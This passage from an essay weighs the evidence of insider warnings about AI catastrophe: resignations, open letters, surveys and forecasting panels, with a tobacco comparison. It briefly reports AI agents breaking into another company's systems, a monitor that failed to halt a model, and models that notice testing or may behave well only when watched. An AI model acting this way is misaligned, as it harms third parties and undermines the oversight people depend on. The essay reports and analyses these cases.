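Hubinger's figure also covers a different period from Coxon's. Coxon wrote about the end of this decade, which was roughly four years away, and Hubinger about the next ten years. If the chance of extinction were exactly 10% over ten years and the risk were the same every year, the chance over the first four would be:

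**1 − 0.9^(4/10) = about 4%**

Hubinger said "greater than" 10% and may expect most of the danger to come early, so this is not his estimate. But his reply does not confirm a 10% chance of extinction by 2030.

Dario Amodei replied four days after the resignation with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) quotes him as writing, "I believe we owe it to humanity to try." Coxon called the essay "a substantial step" towards what he wanted. The blogger paddo is less impressed, pointing out that Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Amodei's reply supports Coxon's account of what senior people fear, but it doesn't show that either man is right about how much slowing down would be enough.

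### The missing documents

Many journalists complained that Coxon had offered no evidence. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) objects that Coxon named no dangerous project, published no emails and gave no example of managers ignoring a warning. She quotes Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" because he had revealed nothing secret about either company's practices.

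The objection is fair when applied to Coxon's charge that the companies are irresponsible, because a listener can't investigate such a general accusation and the company can't easily disprove it. It is less fair when applied to his claim about what colleagues believe, because Hubinger and Marks supplied the evidence for that within a day.

AI companies commonly bind staff to confidentiality, which may explain why a former employee publishes no documents, but readers still can't count the missing documents as evidence. An honest person with damaging emails and a person with no emails might both write a vague post, and readers can't tell from the post alone which of them wrote it. A former employee who wants to be believed can often do better without giving away secrets, by saying which kind of test failed, roughly when, and which officials could request the records.

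### How much do the lost shares prove?

Coxon told Mills that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" because he had left before his equity vested. Leaving at that point has some force as a costly signal, an act too expensive for someone who didn't mean it. Someone who wanted only attention could have waited two months and received the shares too.

A calculating person might still have left early, because the sacrifice makes the warning more persuasive. How much the loss hurt also depends on what else he owned. Losing $1 million matters far less to someone with $20 million than to someone with no savings. Coxon kept his equity in OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares at a reported value of more than $1 trillion, according to Nolan. His holding might be small, but a listener who doesn't know its size cannot tell how large a sacrifice he made.

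Forlini is right that giving up the Anthropic shares protects Coxon from the charge of profiting from the company's public offering, but Coxon still has a stake in the industry through his OpenAI equity. He gains if frightening posts make AI look powerful and raise share prices, and he loses if they lead to a ban. He probably wasn't trying to raise the value of his own shares, since he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic and suggested that a ban might be necessary.

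Fame is a more plausible reward. The blogger paddo notes that *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, which suggests he had arranged the coverage. Coxon told ABC News he had not hoped for a big response. Both may be true, because nobody could have expected his first post to get 169 million views within five days. By paddo's count, Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million.

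In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) attributes the difference to a public already alarmed by the summer's incidents and to the idea that "fear sells". A sacrifice should be weighed against the rewards the person could expect when making it. Coxon could expect a few days of press attention and perhaps a career in campaigning, but not worldwide fame.

Even a perfect signal of sincerity would leave the question of accuracy open. Suppose Coxon's sacrifice convinced a listener that he was completely sincere. Suppose also that a sincere employee would come to fear a catastrophe 40% of the time if the danger were real, and 20% of the time if it weren't, because the evidence is easy to misread. The likelihood ratio is then 2. A listener who started out thinking there was a 5% chance of danger would reach:

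**posterior odds = 1/19 × 2 = 2/19, a probability of about 9.5%**

Giving up ten times as much money would not raise this figure, because the listener is already certain that the employee is sincere. A large sacrifice may also show that someone is very confident. Confident people sometimes have better evidence than hesitant ones, but a listener learns more by asking what the evidence was.

### When is a change of mind evidence?

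A listener may assume that an insider who resigns joined the company calm, saw something alarming and left frightened. Bennington (2020), in *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion*, argues that an expert's change of mind can carry more weight than the same opinion from an expert who has always held it. For this to hold, the change must appear to rest on evidence, and there must be no sign that bias explains it.

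Bennington offers Richard Muller as a likely case of an informative conversion. Muller, a physicist, doubted climate change but later concluded that it was real and mainly caused by humans. A more doubtful case is the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb, who came to think that a piece of an alien craft might be in our solar system. Loeb risked his reputation, perhaps because he had good evidence, or perhaps because he enjoyed the attention.

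Probability theory helps explain why an expert's starting estimate matters. Suppose three experts now all put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% but began with different estimates. Dividing each expert's present odds by their earlier odds gives the likelihood ratio of what they have seen since.

| Expert | Earlier estimate | Present estimate | Likelihood ratio of what they saw |
|---|---|---|---|
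| Former sceptic | 1% | 20% | About 25 |
| Expert whose view has not changed | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Formerly more worried expert | 50% | 20% | 0.25 |

The former sceptic has seen strong evidence of danger, while the expert who used to be more worried has seen something reassuring, even though a newspaper might quote the two as agreeing. The expert whose view never changed may be right, but their opinion doesn't come from anything they saw inside the company.

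These ratios assume that the experts reacted to evidence correctly. But people also change their minds because their friends have, because they have fallen out with a manager, or because the new view brings them an audience. The public also hears about a lopsided sample of these changes, because a researcher who becomes frightened and resigns makes news, while one who becomes calmer usually keeps working and doesn't announce it.

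In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel denies that Coxon had a conversion and calls him a "long-time AGI doomer". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. Goertzel says Coxon belonged to an organised network of people with these fears before he joined either company, and that the network helped him publicise his exit. He accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. Goertzel has his own stake in the matter because he has worked for decades to build AGI.

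If Goertzel is right about Coxon's past, Coxon is like the expert whose view has not changed, and his fear is weak evidence about what happens inside AI companies. He may still be right. He also changed his mind about something, since he took a job at Anthropic and quit four months later.

Coxon's reasons for leaving are more useful than his history. He told Mills that models were becoming harder to monitor, and that their awareness of being tested had gone from science fiction to "a daily fact". He told ABC News that conversations about the big risks had become more frequent in recent months, and now came up about twice a week wherever one worked in the company. Other employees could confirm or deny this, regardless of what Coxon believed before he joined.

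In *Two dire warnings*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, pairs Coxon's resignation with a warning from the mathematician Terence Tao. Marcus recalls that Tao was optimistic in 2024 about people and machines coexisting, but says Tao has lately been raising questions. Goertzel's objection does not apply to Tao, because Tao moved away from an optimistic view he had stated publicly. His change of mind is most informative about what AI can do in mathematics, since being a great mathematician doesn't make him an authority on extinction.

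### Three other departures

Geoffrey Hinton gave up little money when he left Google in 2023, since he was 75 and ready to retire. But he damaged the standing of his life's work, which he said part of him now regretted. He had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but he changed his mind after seeing what the new language models could do. He also reasoned that digital systems have an advantage over brains, because many copies of one system can learn different things and share what they learn almost instantly.

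Hinton fits Bennington's conditions better than Coxon does. He is an expert on the systems, he moved away from a view that suited him, and he explained why. Other experts could examine his reasons without secret information, and some, like Yann LeCun, were not persuaded. Hinton now puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. His argument about copies explains why AI might overtake people, but that estimate doesn't follow from it.

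Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and policy at OpenAI, took a larger financial risk. When he left in 2024, having lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise a former employer. He expected to lose shares he had already earned, which by his account made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI backed down after the terms became public, but that doesn't weaken the signal, because he had refused before he knew the company would do so.

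Kokotajlo gained little by refusing to sign the agreement except the freedom to speak, so his refusal is a clearer sign of sincerity than leaving before shares vest. If such agreements mean that former employees could lose most of their savings by criticising a company, listeners should not be reassured by how few of them do.

Confidentiality agreements, by contrast, restrict what people may reveal rather than whether they may criticise. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and ten other current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter with two people from Google DeepMind, saying that such agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observes that the signatories gave few details, which is also the main complaint about Coxon.

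David Robinson gave more details when he left OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he was responsible for the safety reports on 12 launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he criticised OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when something goes wrong. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow in scale as systems become more capable.

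A Chinese account of the essay, 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, reports his most specific charge. That summer, OpenAI had accidentally let loose a group of AI agents that broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI tightened its safeguards, but they soon failed again. A monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training but did not shut it down, and a person stopped the run two and a half hours later. Robinson also wrote that, to his knowledge, he had never met an OpenAI colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

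A non-expert can learn more about how a company behaves from these statements than from Coxon's. They concern Robinson's own field, and if he had the timing of the alarm wrong, OpenAI could produce the records. The company replied only that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson had led the drafting of OpenAI's current framework for handling dangerous abilities, so he was criticising a system he had helped build. He might be trying to distance himself from it before something worse happens, but that would make little sense unless he expected something worse.

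Robinson also wants AI companies to run themselves more like nuclear plants, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. The alarm that went unanswered for two and a half hours makes this sound sensible, but it doesn't show what the changes would cost or whether they would work on systems that may behave well only when watched.

### What the people who stay believe

Fear of extinction can lead insiders to join an AI company as well as to leave one, though sceptics often ask why anyone who really had that fear would keep working on AI. Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, joined the company's board and its safety committee the day after Coxon left Anthropic, and the same kind of fear motivated both of them. Axios quotes Christiano as expecting that people will "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it without better alignment,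 in which case most people could die.

Marks explains why companies keep building much as Krueger does, by commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, according to Nolan. Hubinger said he believed that Anthropic was trying its best. A frightened researcher can make a strong case for staying. If one person's work lowered the chance of everyone dying from 10% to 9.99%, it would save 800,000 lives on average in a world of 8 billion people:

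**0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000**

But nobody can measure an effect of 0.01 percentage points, or rule out that the researcher's work speeds up the race and raises the risk by as much. The argument also suits anyone who wants to keep a large salary, and an honest researcher could find it convincing partly for that reason.

Staying is therefore poor evidence about what someone believes. Suppose that in a given year 90% of employees who fear extinction stay in their jobs, as do 95% of those who don't. Learning that an employee has stayed gives a likelihood ratio of 90/95, or about 0.95, which hardly changes the probability that this person fears extinction. The sceptics' question would be a strong objection only if frightened employees nearly always resigned.

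Departures can still change what a company's remaining staff appear to think. According to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. Suppose half of a group of 100 people are very worried. If 30 of the worried people and 10 of the others leave, the worried share falls from 50% to 33%, although no one has changed their mind. A journalist who surveyed the group before and after might report that concern was fading.

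Recruitment can have the opposite effect. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, presents itself as the company most concerned with safety, so it attracts people who were already worried. The senior employees Marks mentioned may be more worried because they know more, or because those who joined early were the most worried to begin with. Asking them how worried they were on their first day, and what has changed that since, would help to show which explanation is right. They could answer without resigning, just as more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter in July 2026 while still in their jobs.

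## Does it add evidence when many insiders agree?

How much evidence each insider's agreement adds depends on how they all came to agree. More than 1,300 signatures look like much stronger evidence than one resignation, and Senator Bernie Sanders made a similar argument on the BBC programme *Newsnight*. According to Ball, Sanders said people would have to be "morons" not to listen when the experts themselves were giving the warning, including Geoffrey Hinton and not just junior developers.

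### When a second believer adds nothing

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more about the subject by polling the followers, even though each is exactly as reliable as he is. Likewise, if four people repeat a rumour they heard from the same neighbour and never checked, hearing it from all four is no better evidence than hearing it from one.

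Goldman proves this with likelihood ratios. In the formulas below, H is the claim, X means the first person believes it, and Y means the second person believes it. P(X | H) is the probability that the first person believes the claim if it is true, and P(X | not H) is the probability that they believe it if it is false.

**ratio for one believer = P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)**

**ratio for two believers = [P(X | H) × P(Y | X and H)] ÷ [P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and not H)]**

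The second formula has two new terms. P(Y | X and H) is the probability that the second person believes the claim, given that the first person does and the claim is true. P(Y | X and not H) is the corresponding probability if the claim is false. If the two are equal, they cancel out, which leaves the formula for one believer.

A blind follower is certain to agree with the first person whether the claim is true or false, so their agreement adds no evidence. Someone who agrees only 80% of the time, or 40%, also adds none if that rate is the same in both cases. The second person's agreement adds evidence only if they would have been less likely to agree had the first person been wrong.

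Goldman describes two ways a second person's agreement can add evidence. The second person may have separate evidence, like another eyewitness or a scientist who ran a different experiment. Or they may start from the first person's reasons, look for flaws the first person missed, and agree only after finding none. Two witnesses are conditionally independent when the truth of the claim is the only thing that links their opinions. Goldman's proof requires only partial independence for the second opinion to add evidence.

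A small group of experts who think independently can outweigh a larger group who rely on each other's opinions. Goldman says that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he wouldn't advise a novice to side with the creationists, because he thinks they depend more heavily on their leaders' opinions. The philosopher John Pollock suggested that novices could presume experts to be independent until they learned otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field are often influenced by the same third person or group. This concern applies especially to AI companies, whose employees read the same papers and often used to work together.

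### Followers who choose whom to follow

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) denies that dependent opinions are always worthless. He argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of the guru and the rumour are unconvincing. He also defends, with qualifications, siding with the view that more experts hold.

One way a follower can add evidence is by being careful about whom to follow. Imagine a manager who can't interpret safety tests but knows which researchers are careful. Half of them are, and these give a warning 80% of the time when a model is dangerous and 10% of the time when it isn't. The careless half give a warning 50% of the time either way. The manager backs 90% of the careful researchers' warnings and 30% of the careless ones'. An outsider can't tell which kind of researcher has given a particular warning, so for the outsider its likelihood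 ratio is:

**(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.65 ÷ 0.30 = about 2.2**

If the manager backs the warning, the ratio becomes:

**(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.435 ÷ 0.12 = about 3.6**

The manager has never looked at a test result, but the manager's support is still evidence because it suggests that the researcher is one of the careful ones. This is consistent with Goldman's algebra, since from the outsider's point of view the manager is more likely to agree with a true warning than with a false one, so the two probabilities don't cancel. A person can therefore add to the case even while relying entirely on someone else's judgement of the evidence.

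The philosopher Jennifer Lackey similarly argues in her work on dependent belief that people who rely on a source can still add something if they keep checking whether it deserves their trust. Her *Experts and Peer Disagreement* also contrasts treating an expert as an authority, whose word replaces one's own reasons, with treating the expert as an adviser, whose word is weighed against them. She objects that the first approach leaves people unable to reject even an outrageous claim, such as a trusted pastor's claim that women are morally inferior to men. If a company's staff treated their chief scientist as an authority, their agreement would add very little to the scientist's own opinion, but it would add more if they treated the scientist as an adviser.

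Coady also draws on economists' research into information cascades, which can make even sensible people's agreement uninformative. If people decide one after another whether to sign a petition, and the first two sign, a third person with mildly reassuring evidence may reasonably conclude that two people's evidence outweighs their own, and sign too. Every later person is in the same position, so signatures after the first two no longer reveal the signers' own evidence.

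### Ten signatures

In an example with ten signatories, a listener again starts by thinking there is a 5% chance that a danger is real, and the first signature has a likelihood ratio of 2. The table shows how much the listener's final estimate depends on the assumptions made about the other nine people.

| The other nine signatories | Combined likelihood ratio | Listener's estimate |
|---|---|---|
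| Merely follow the first | 2 | 9.5% |
| Each add a ratio of 1.2 | 2 × 1.2⁹ = about 10.3 | 35% |
| Are all independent, with a ratio of 2 each | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 98% |

The same ten names can therefore leave the listener thinking that the danger is unlikely or almost certain, depending on how the signatories reached their opinions. The listener can't learn this from the list.

Holding the ratio at 1.2 is a simplification, because later signatures should usually add less. Each new signatory shares evidence with more of the people who have already signed. If the second signature had a ratio of 1.2, the third 1.1, the fourth 1.05, and so on, with the amount above 1 halving each time, the combined ratio would be only about 2.9 and the estimate about 13%. A constant 1.2 would also produce odds more than a hundred digits long for 1,300 signatures, which is more certainty than any petition can justify.

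Refusals are evidence too. If each employee would independently sign 60% of the time when the danger is real and 40% of the time when it isn't, a signature has a ratio of 1.5 and a refusal has a ratio of 0.4 divided by 0.6, or about 0.67. If 20 employees consider the petition and ten sign, the signatures and refusals cancel exactly, and the listener should stay at 5%. An open letter lists the people who signed it but not those who read it and declined.

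### The July letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' letter, says that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Its signatories see "a real risk" that AI will then advance faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow progress at all the leading companies.

The letter's signatories don't ask anyone to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. The letter also gives no probability and doesn't mention extinction. A person who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it as readily as Evan Hubinger, who puts it above 10%, so the signatures don't confirm Hubinger's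 figure.

The letter is strong evidence of what insiders think. Each signature is an example of concern about losing control of AI, so counting signatures is the right way to judge whether that concern is common in these companies, even if some signatories persuaded the others. The number of signatures makes it very hard to maintain that Jacob Coxon was describing the fears of a small clique. Whether the signatories formed their views independently matters only when someone uses the signatures to judge whether the concern is justified.

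The signatories' interests are less varied than their number suggests. The signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* also lists Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Mistral AI among their employers. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that the agreement was striking because the industry had so many bitter rivalries. They do make it unlikely that the letter was meant to benefit one company. But all the companies might prefer a slowdown that also binds their competitors, and all of them benefit if investors think they are close to automating research.

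Many of the signatories also share a history. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, as did Jan Leike, another signatory. The signatories had just seen the same alarming news, the break-in at Hugging Face. If that incident was less significant than it seemed, it could have misled hundreds of them at once.

Signing the letter was also fairly safe. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, so employees who signed were publicly agreeing with their employers. Demanding an immediate slowdown would have been riskier, and therefore stronger evidence of concern. Roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and presumably so are many of the signatories' own savings.

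Later signatories could see who had signed before them. An early version of the letter had 1,171 names, and Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 by the start of August. Some may have waited for permission to say what they already thought. Others may have signed because they reasoned that so many senior scientists were unlikely to be wrong, and their signatures would add little evidence.

The comments that some signatories attached are more useful than the total number of signatories, because they explain why people signed. The early version included 76 comments. Dawn Song of Meta cited her own evaluation work, in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI's abilities at Google, wrote that the recent pace of progress had been a shock. Both comments come from people who measure what AI can do, and other researchers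 can repeat the measurements.

Other signatories gave sensible reasons for signing that are not evidence that AI will escape control. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that the companies might need to coordinate. Laura Weidinger of Google began her comment with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity".

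### The November statement

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a very different statement on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". They say it warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it.

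*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a statement signed by people who rarely agree about AI, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, and three mathematicians who won the Fields Medal. Max Tegmark, who campaigns on the dangers of AI, signed it, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. By November 24 the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, according to the newsletter *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

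This group's stakes vary much more than those of the July signatories. Igor Babuschkin runs one AI company and co-founded another, xAI, which competes with Anthropic. Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, distributes models that anyone can download. Mary Rasenberger leads the Authors Guild, and several signatories run groups that want to pause AI development. No single bias could explain why all these people signed. But many of them have their own reasons to dislike Anthropic, and different motives can lead people to the same conclusion.

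The signatories' evidence varies less than their personal stakes in the issue. Most of the prominent signatories have never worked at Anthropic and would have had to rely on public documents, news reports and the organisers' account. A Fields Medal doesn't give a signatory inside knowledge of a company. The signatories also endorsed a text that someone else had written, so the shared wording isn't evidence that they reached the same view independently.

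Readers can check some of the charges without relying on the signatories. The center says that Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause on its own initiative in February 2026, and anyone can compare the old and new versions of the policy. The number of signatures doesn't affect whether that charge is true. The signatures are better evidence about whether the change matters, because people with very different views of AI all thought it did.

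The November signatures shouldn't count as another thousand warnings of catastrophe. The signatories state that Anthropic gives such warnings, which a person can accept while thinking the warnings are nonsense. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the statement as a challenge to the company over the gap between its safety branding and its conduct. Someone who fears extinction and someone who fears only a powerful monopoly could both agree with that criticism. Johnston signed the November statement despite having called the July letter, which Amodei signed, a warning that people should heed. These positions are consistent, because a company's leaders can be right about a danger and still handle it badly.

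### Who joins, who leaves and who stays outside

Even if AI company employees all thought independently, they would not be a fair sample of people who understand AI. Someone who thinks AI will transform the world has more reason to work at these companies than someone who thinks it is overrated. Believing that AI will be transformative also makes both great benefits and great dangers seem more likely. This is a selection effect, because the people we hear from have already been filtered by what they believe.

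If people who already worry about AI are more likely to join AI companies, concern can be widespread there without anyone learning anything at work. Take 1,000 equally skilled graduates, of whom 200 think AI could cause a catastrophe and 800 don't. If 30% of the worried graduates join AI companies and 5% of the others do, the companies hire 60 worried people and 40 others. Concern is then three times as common among the new employees (60%) as it was among the graduates (20%), before any of them has seen inside evidence. A journalist who compared employees with outsiders might wrongly conclude that inside knowledge had made the employees worried.

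Resignations by worried employees can have the opposite effect, so an outsider who sees only the resulting mix of opinions can't tell whether employees are more or less worried than a neutral person would be after seeing the evidence inside the companies.

Critics outside the companies are also a selected group. Some never wanted jobs there because they never believed AI would amount to much. Journalists looking for the other side of a story tend to call people who have already taken a firm position, which leaves out the many researchers who are unsure. An academic who publicly dismissed the danger years ago may find it easier to attract invitations by repeating that view than by revising it. Averaging the views of insiders and their best-known critics would therefore combine two biased samples, and the biases might not cancel.

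A panel of specialists from outside the companies may still lean one way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, of whom only nine worked for a leading AI company and 102 at universities. This largely avoids the companies' hiring filter. But 269 of the 272 had spent at least two years working on AI risk, which people seldom do if they think the risk is imaginary. The study also used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. This can correct individual mistakes, but it makes the final answers less independent than the first.

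### Asking researchers outside the companies

Surveys of AI researchers can reach people who would never sign a letter. In the best-known, 2,778 researchers were surveyed in 2023 about several aspects of AI's future. In response to one version of a question, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures, so reports of "the average researcher's" view can differ greatly depending on whether they use the mean or the median.

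*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, using a very similar question. Before the speakers began, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The paper attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, and also to changes in the question and answer format and more than two years of progress in AI. Polling only that audience would have given a very misleading picture of what AI researchers think.

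Small changes in wording can also alter the result. In a 2022 survey that Nolan describes, the typical researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe from AI advances. When the question asked specifically about people losing control of AI, the figure was 10%. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Mentioning loss of control probably made the danger easier to imagine. Hubinger's figure for the next decade is close to the higher answer, but different wording might have halved the researchers' figure.

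UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question about what worried them most about AI. The team found a "very different story" from the popular picture of computer scientists fixated on extinction. This doesn't contradict the 5% median, which comes from asking researchers about extinction directly, whether or not it was on their minds. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry most about disinformation, because it is already happening.

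Questions about speed have the same problem. In a survey that Tech Brew (2025) reported, 40% of researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% favoured it. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys measure different opinions, since a person can oppose maximum speed without wanting to slow down, so comparing them can't show whether opposition has grown. The newer result still shows that support for slowing down extends beyond the people who sign letters.

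Most researchers ignore such surveys, and those who reply may be unusually interested in the subject. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could have experiences, tried to limit this problem by not revealing its topic in the invitation. This makes people with strong opinions on the topic less likely to dominate the replies, but only 6.2% of the AI researchers who received the invitation took part, and the views of the rest remain unknown.

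### Does knowing more about AI safety make people more worried?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9%, or about ten people, were safety researchers, most of whom came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that Field belonged to.

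The respondents rated how well they knew various technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Campaigners and sceptics could therefore both support their views with accurate results from the same group.

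Only 10% of the people Field contacted responded, so even the 77% is uncertain. The true figure for everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 8%, if all the nonrespondents disagreed, to about 98%, if they all agreed. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone can't rule them out.

Field's main finding concerns how well respondents knew ideas from safety research. Sixty-three per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Those who knew it better were less likely to think that others overstate the risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew this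 idea well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. If he is right, a novice should give less weight to sceptics who don't know the arguments they are dismissing. But worry may also lead people to read about safety. People who know the vocabulary of astrology are probably more likely to believe in it, but that isn't evidence for astrology. The ten or so safety researchers could also account for much of the correlation, since they know the terms very well and are very worried.

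The survey also included a small experiment. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four passages, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention catastrophe. If the sceptics lacked only information, the warnings should have changed their minds more than the news article did. Opinions hardly changed, and the differences between the passages were too small to show a definite effect. This supports the view that familiarity reflects earlier beliefs, but not strongly. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, and the readings took less than five minutes, whereas a term's worth of study might change opinions more.

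People can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of respondents (51%) agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, although most of them didn't know the name for that argument. A better test would ask sceptics to state the argument in plain words and say where it goes wrong. Worried researchers should take a similar test, since Field found that they were slightly less familiar with some standard machine-learning concepts.

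His results also cast some doubt on the idea that people become more worried as they get closer to the technology. Industry respondents were the group most inclined to think people overstate the risks, slightly more than academics and much more than safety researchers. Only about 18 respondents worked in industry, and working in machine learning is not the same as working on the most advanced models. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that the July signatories speak for everyone who builds AI.

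### Forecasting panels

Forecasting panels choose some of their members independently of the companies' hiring filter. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters. The superforecasters qualified by making unusually accurate predictions about world politics, so their place on the panel doesn't depend on their views on AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers. Readers can use those explanations to check whether two forecasters agree for the same reason, which a list of signatures rarely shows.

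Careful panels can still produce misleading numbers. For one early result, experts on a Forecasting Research Institute panel predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled the "rapid" scenario for AI progress. The result, 23%, looked like the chance that AI would progress rapidly by 2030. But an expert who expects 23% of the panel to choose that scenario expects most members to choose something else, and may think rapid progress very unlikely. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed this out, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

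Because the panel surveys the same people repeatedly, it can also show whether they have changed their minds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first repeat of a question from the original survey, after about a year. A shift among the same forecasters can't come from worried people joining or leaving a company, but it can come from some members dropping out of the panel or from all of them reading the same news.

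Panels can also separate disagreements about how fast AI will improve from disagreements about what would follow. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predicted that losses from cybercrime by 2031 would be about 52% higher if AI progressed rapidly than if it progressed slowly. Two people who argue about AI risk may accept that comparison and disagree only about how fast AI will progress. By 2031 anyone will be able to compare the predicted losses with the actual ones, but only for the pace of progress that occurred.

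## How did outsiders learn what tobacco companies knew?

The dispute over smoking is settled, unlike the one over AI catastrophe, so readers can use it to test how well the signs of a trustworthy speaker would have served a non-expert while the dispute was still going on.

On January 4, 1954, American cigarette makers and tobacco growers placed a full-page advertisement, *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954), in more than 400 newspapers. It ran in the name of a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC), and responded to reports linking smoking with lung cancer. The makers and growers wrote that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of the disease, said they believed their products were harmless, and promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health".

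Readers could easily see that the advertisement's sponsors all made, grew or sold tobacco, and would probably have denied the danger whether or not it existed. Its appeal to "distinguished authorities" was harder to judge. Some of the doctors it relied on thought the cancer theory might have merit and only wanted more research.

The companies' own scientists were less doubtful. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed 78 scientific papers and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. By 1962 his colleague Alan Rodgman called the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence in their favour "scant". The executives may still have been sincere in 1954. An industry lawyer recalled that many of them expected the claims to prove false.

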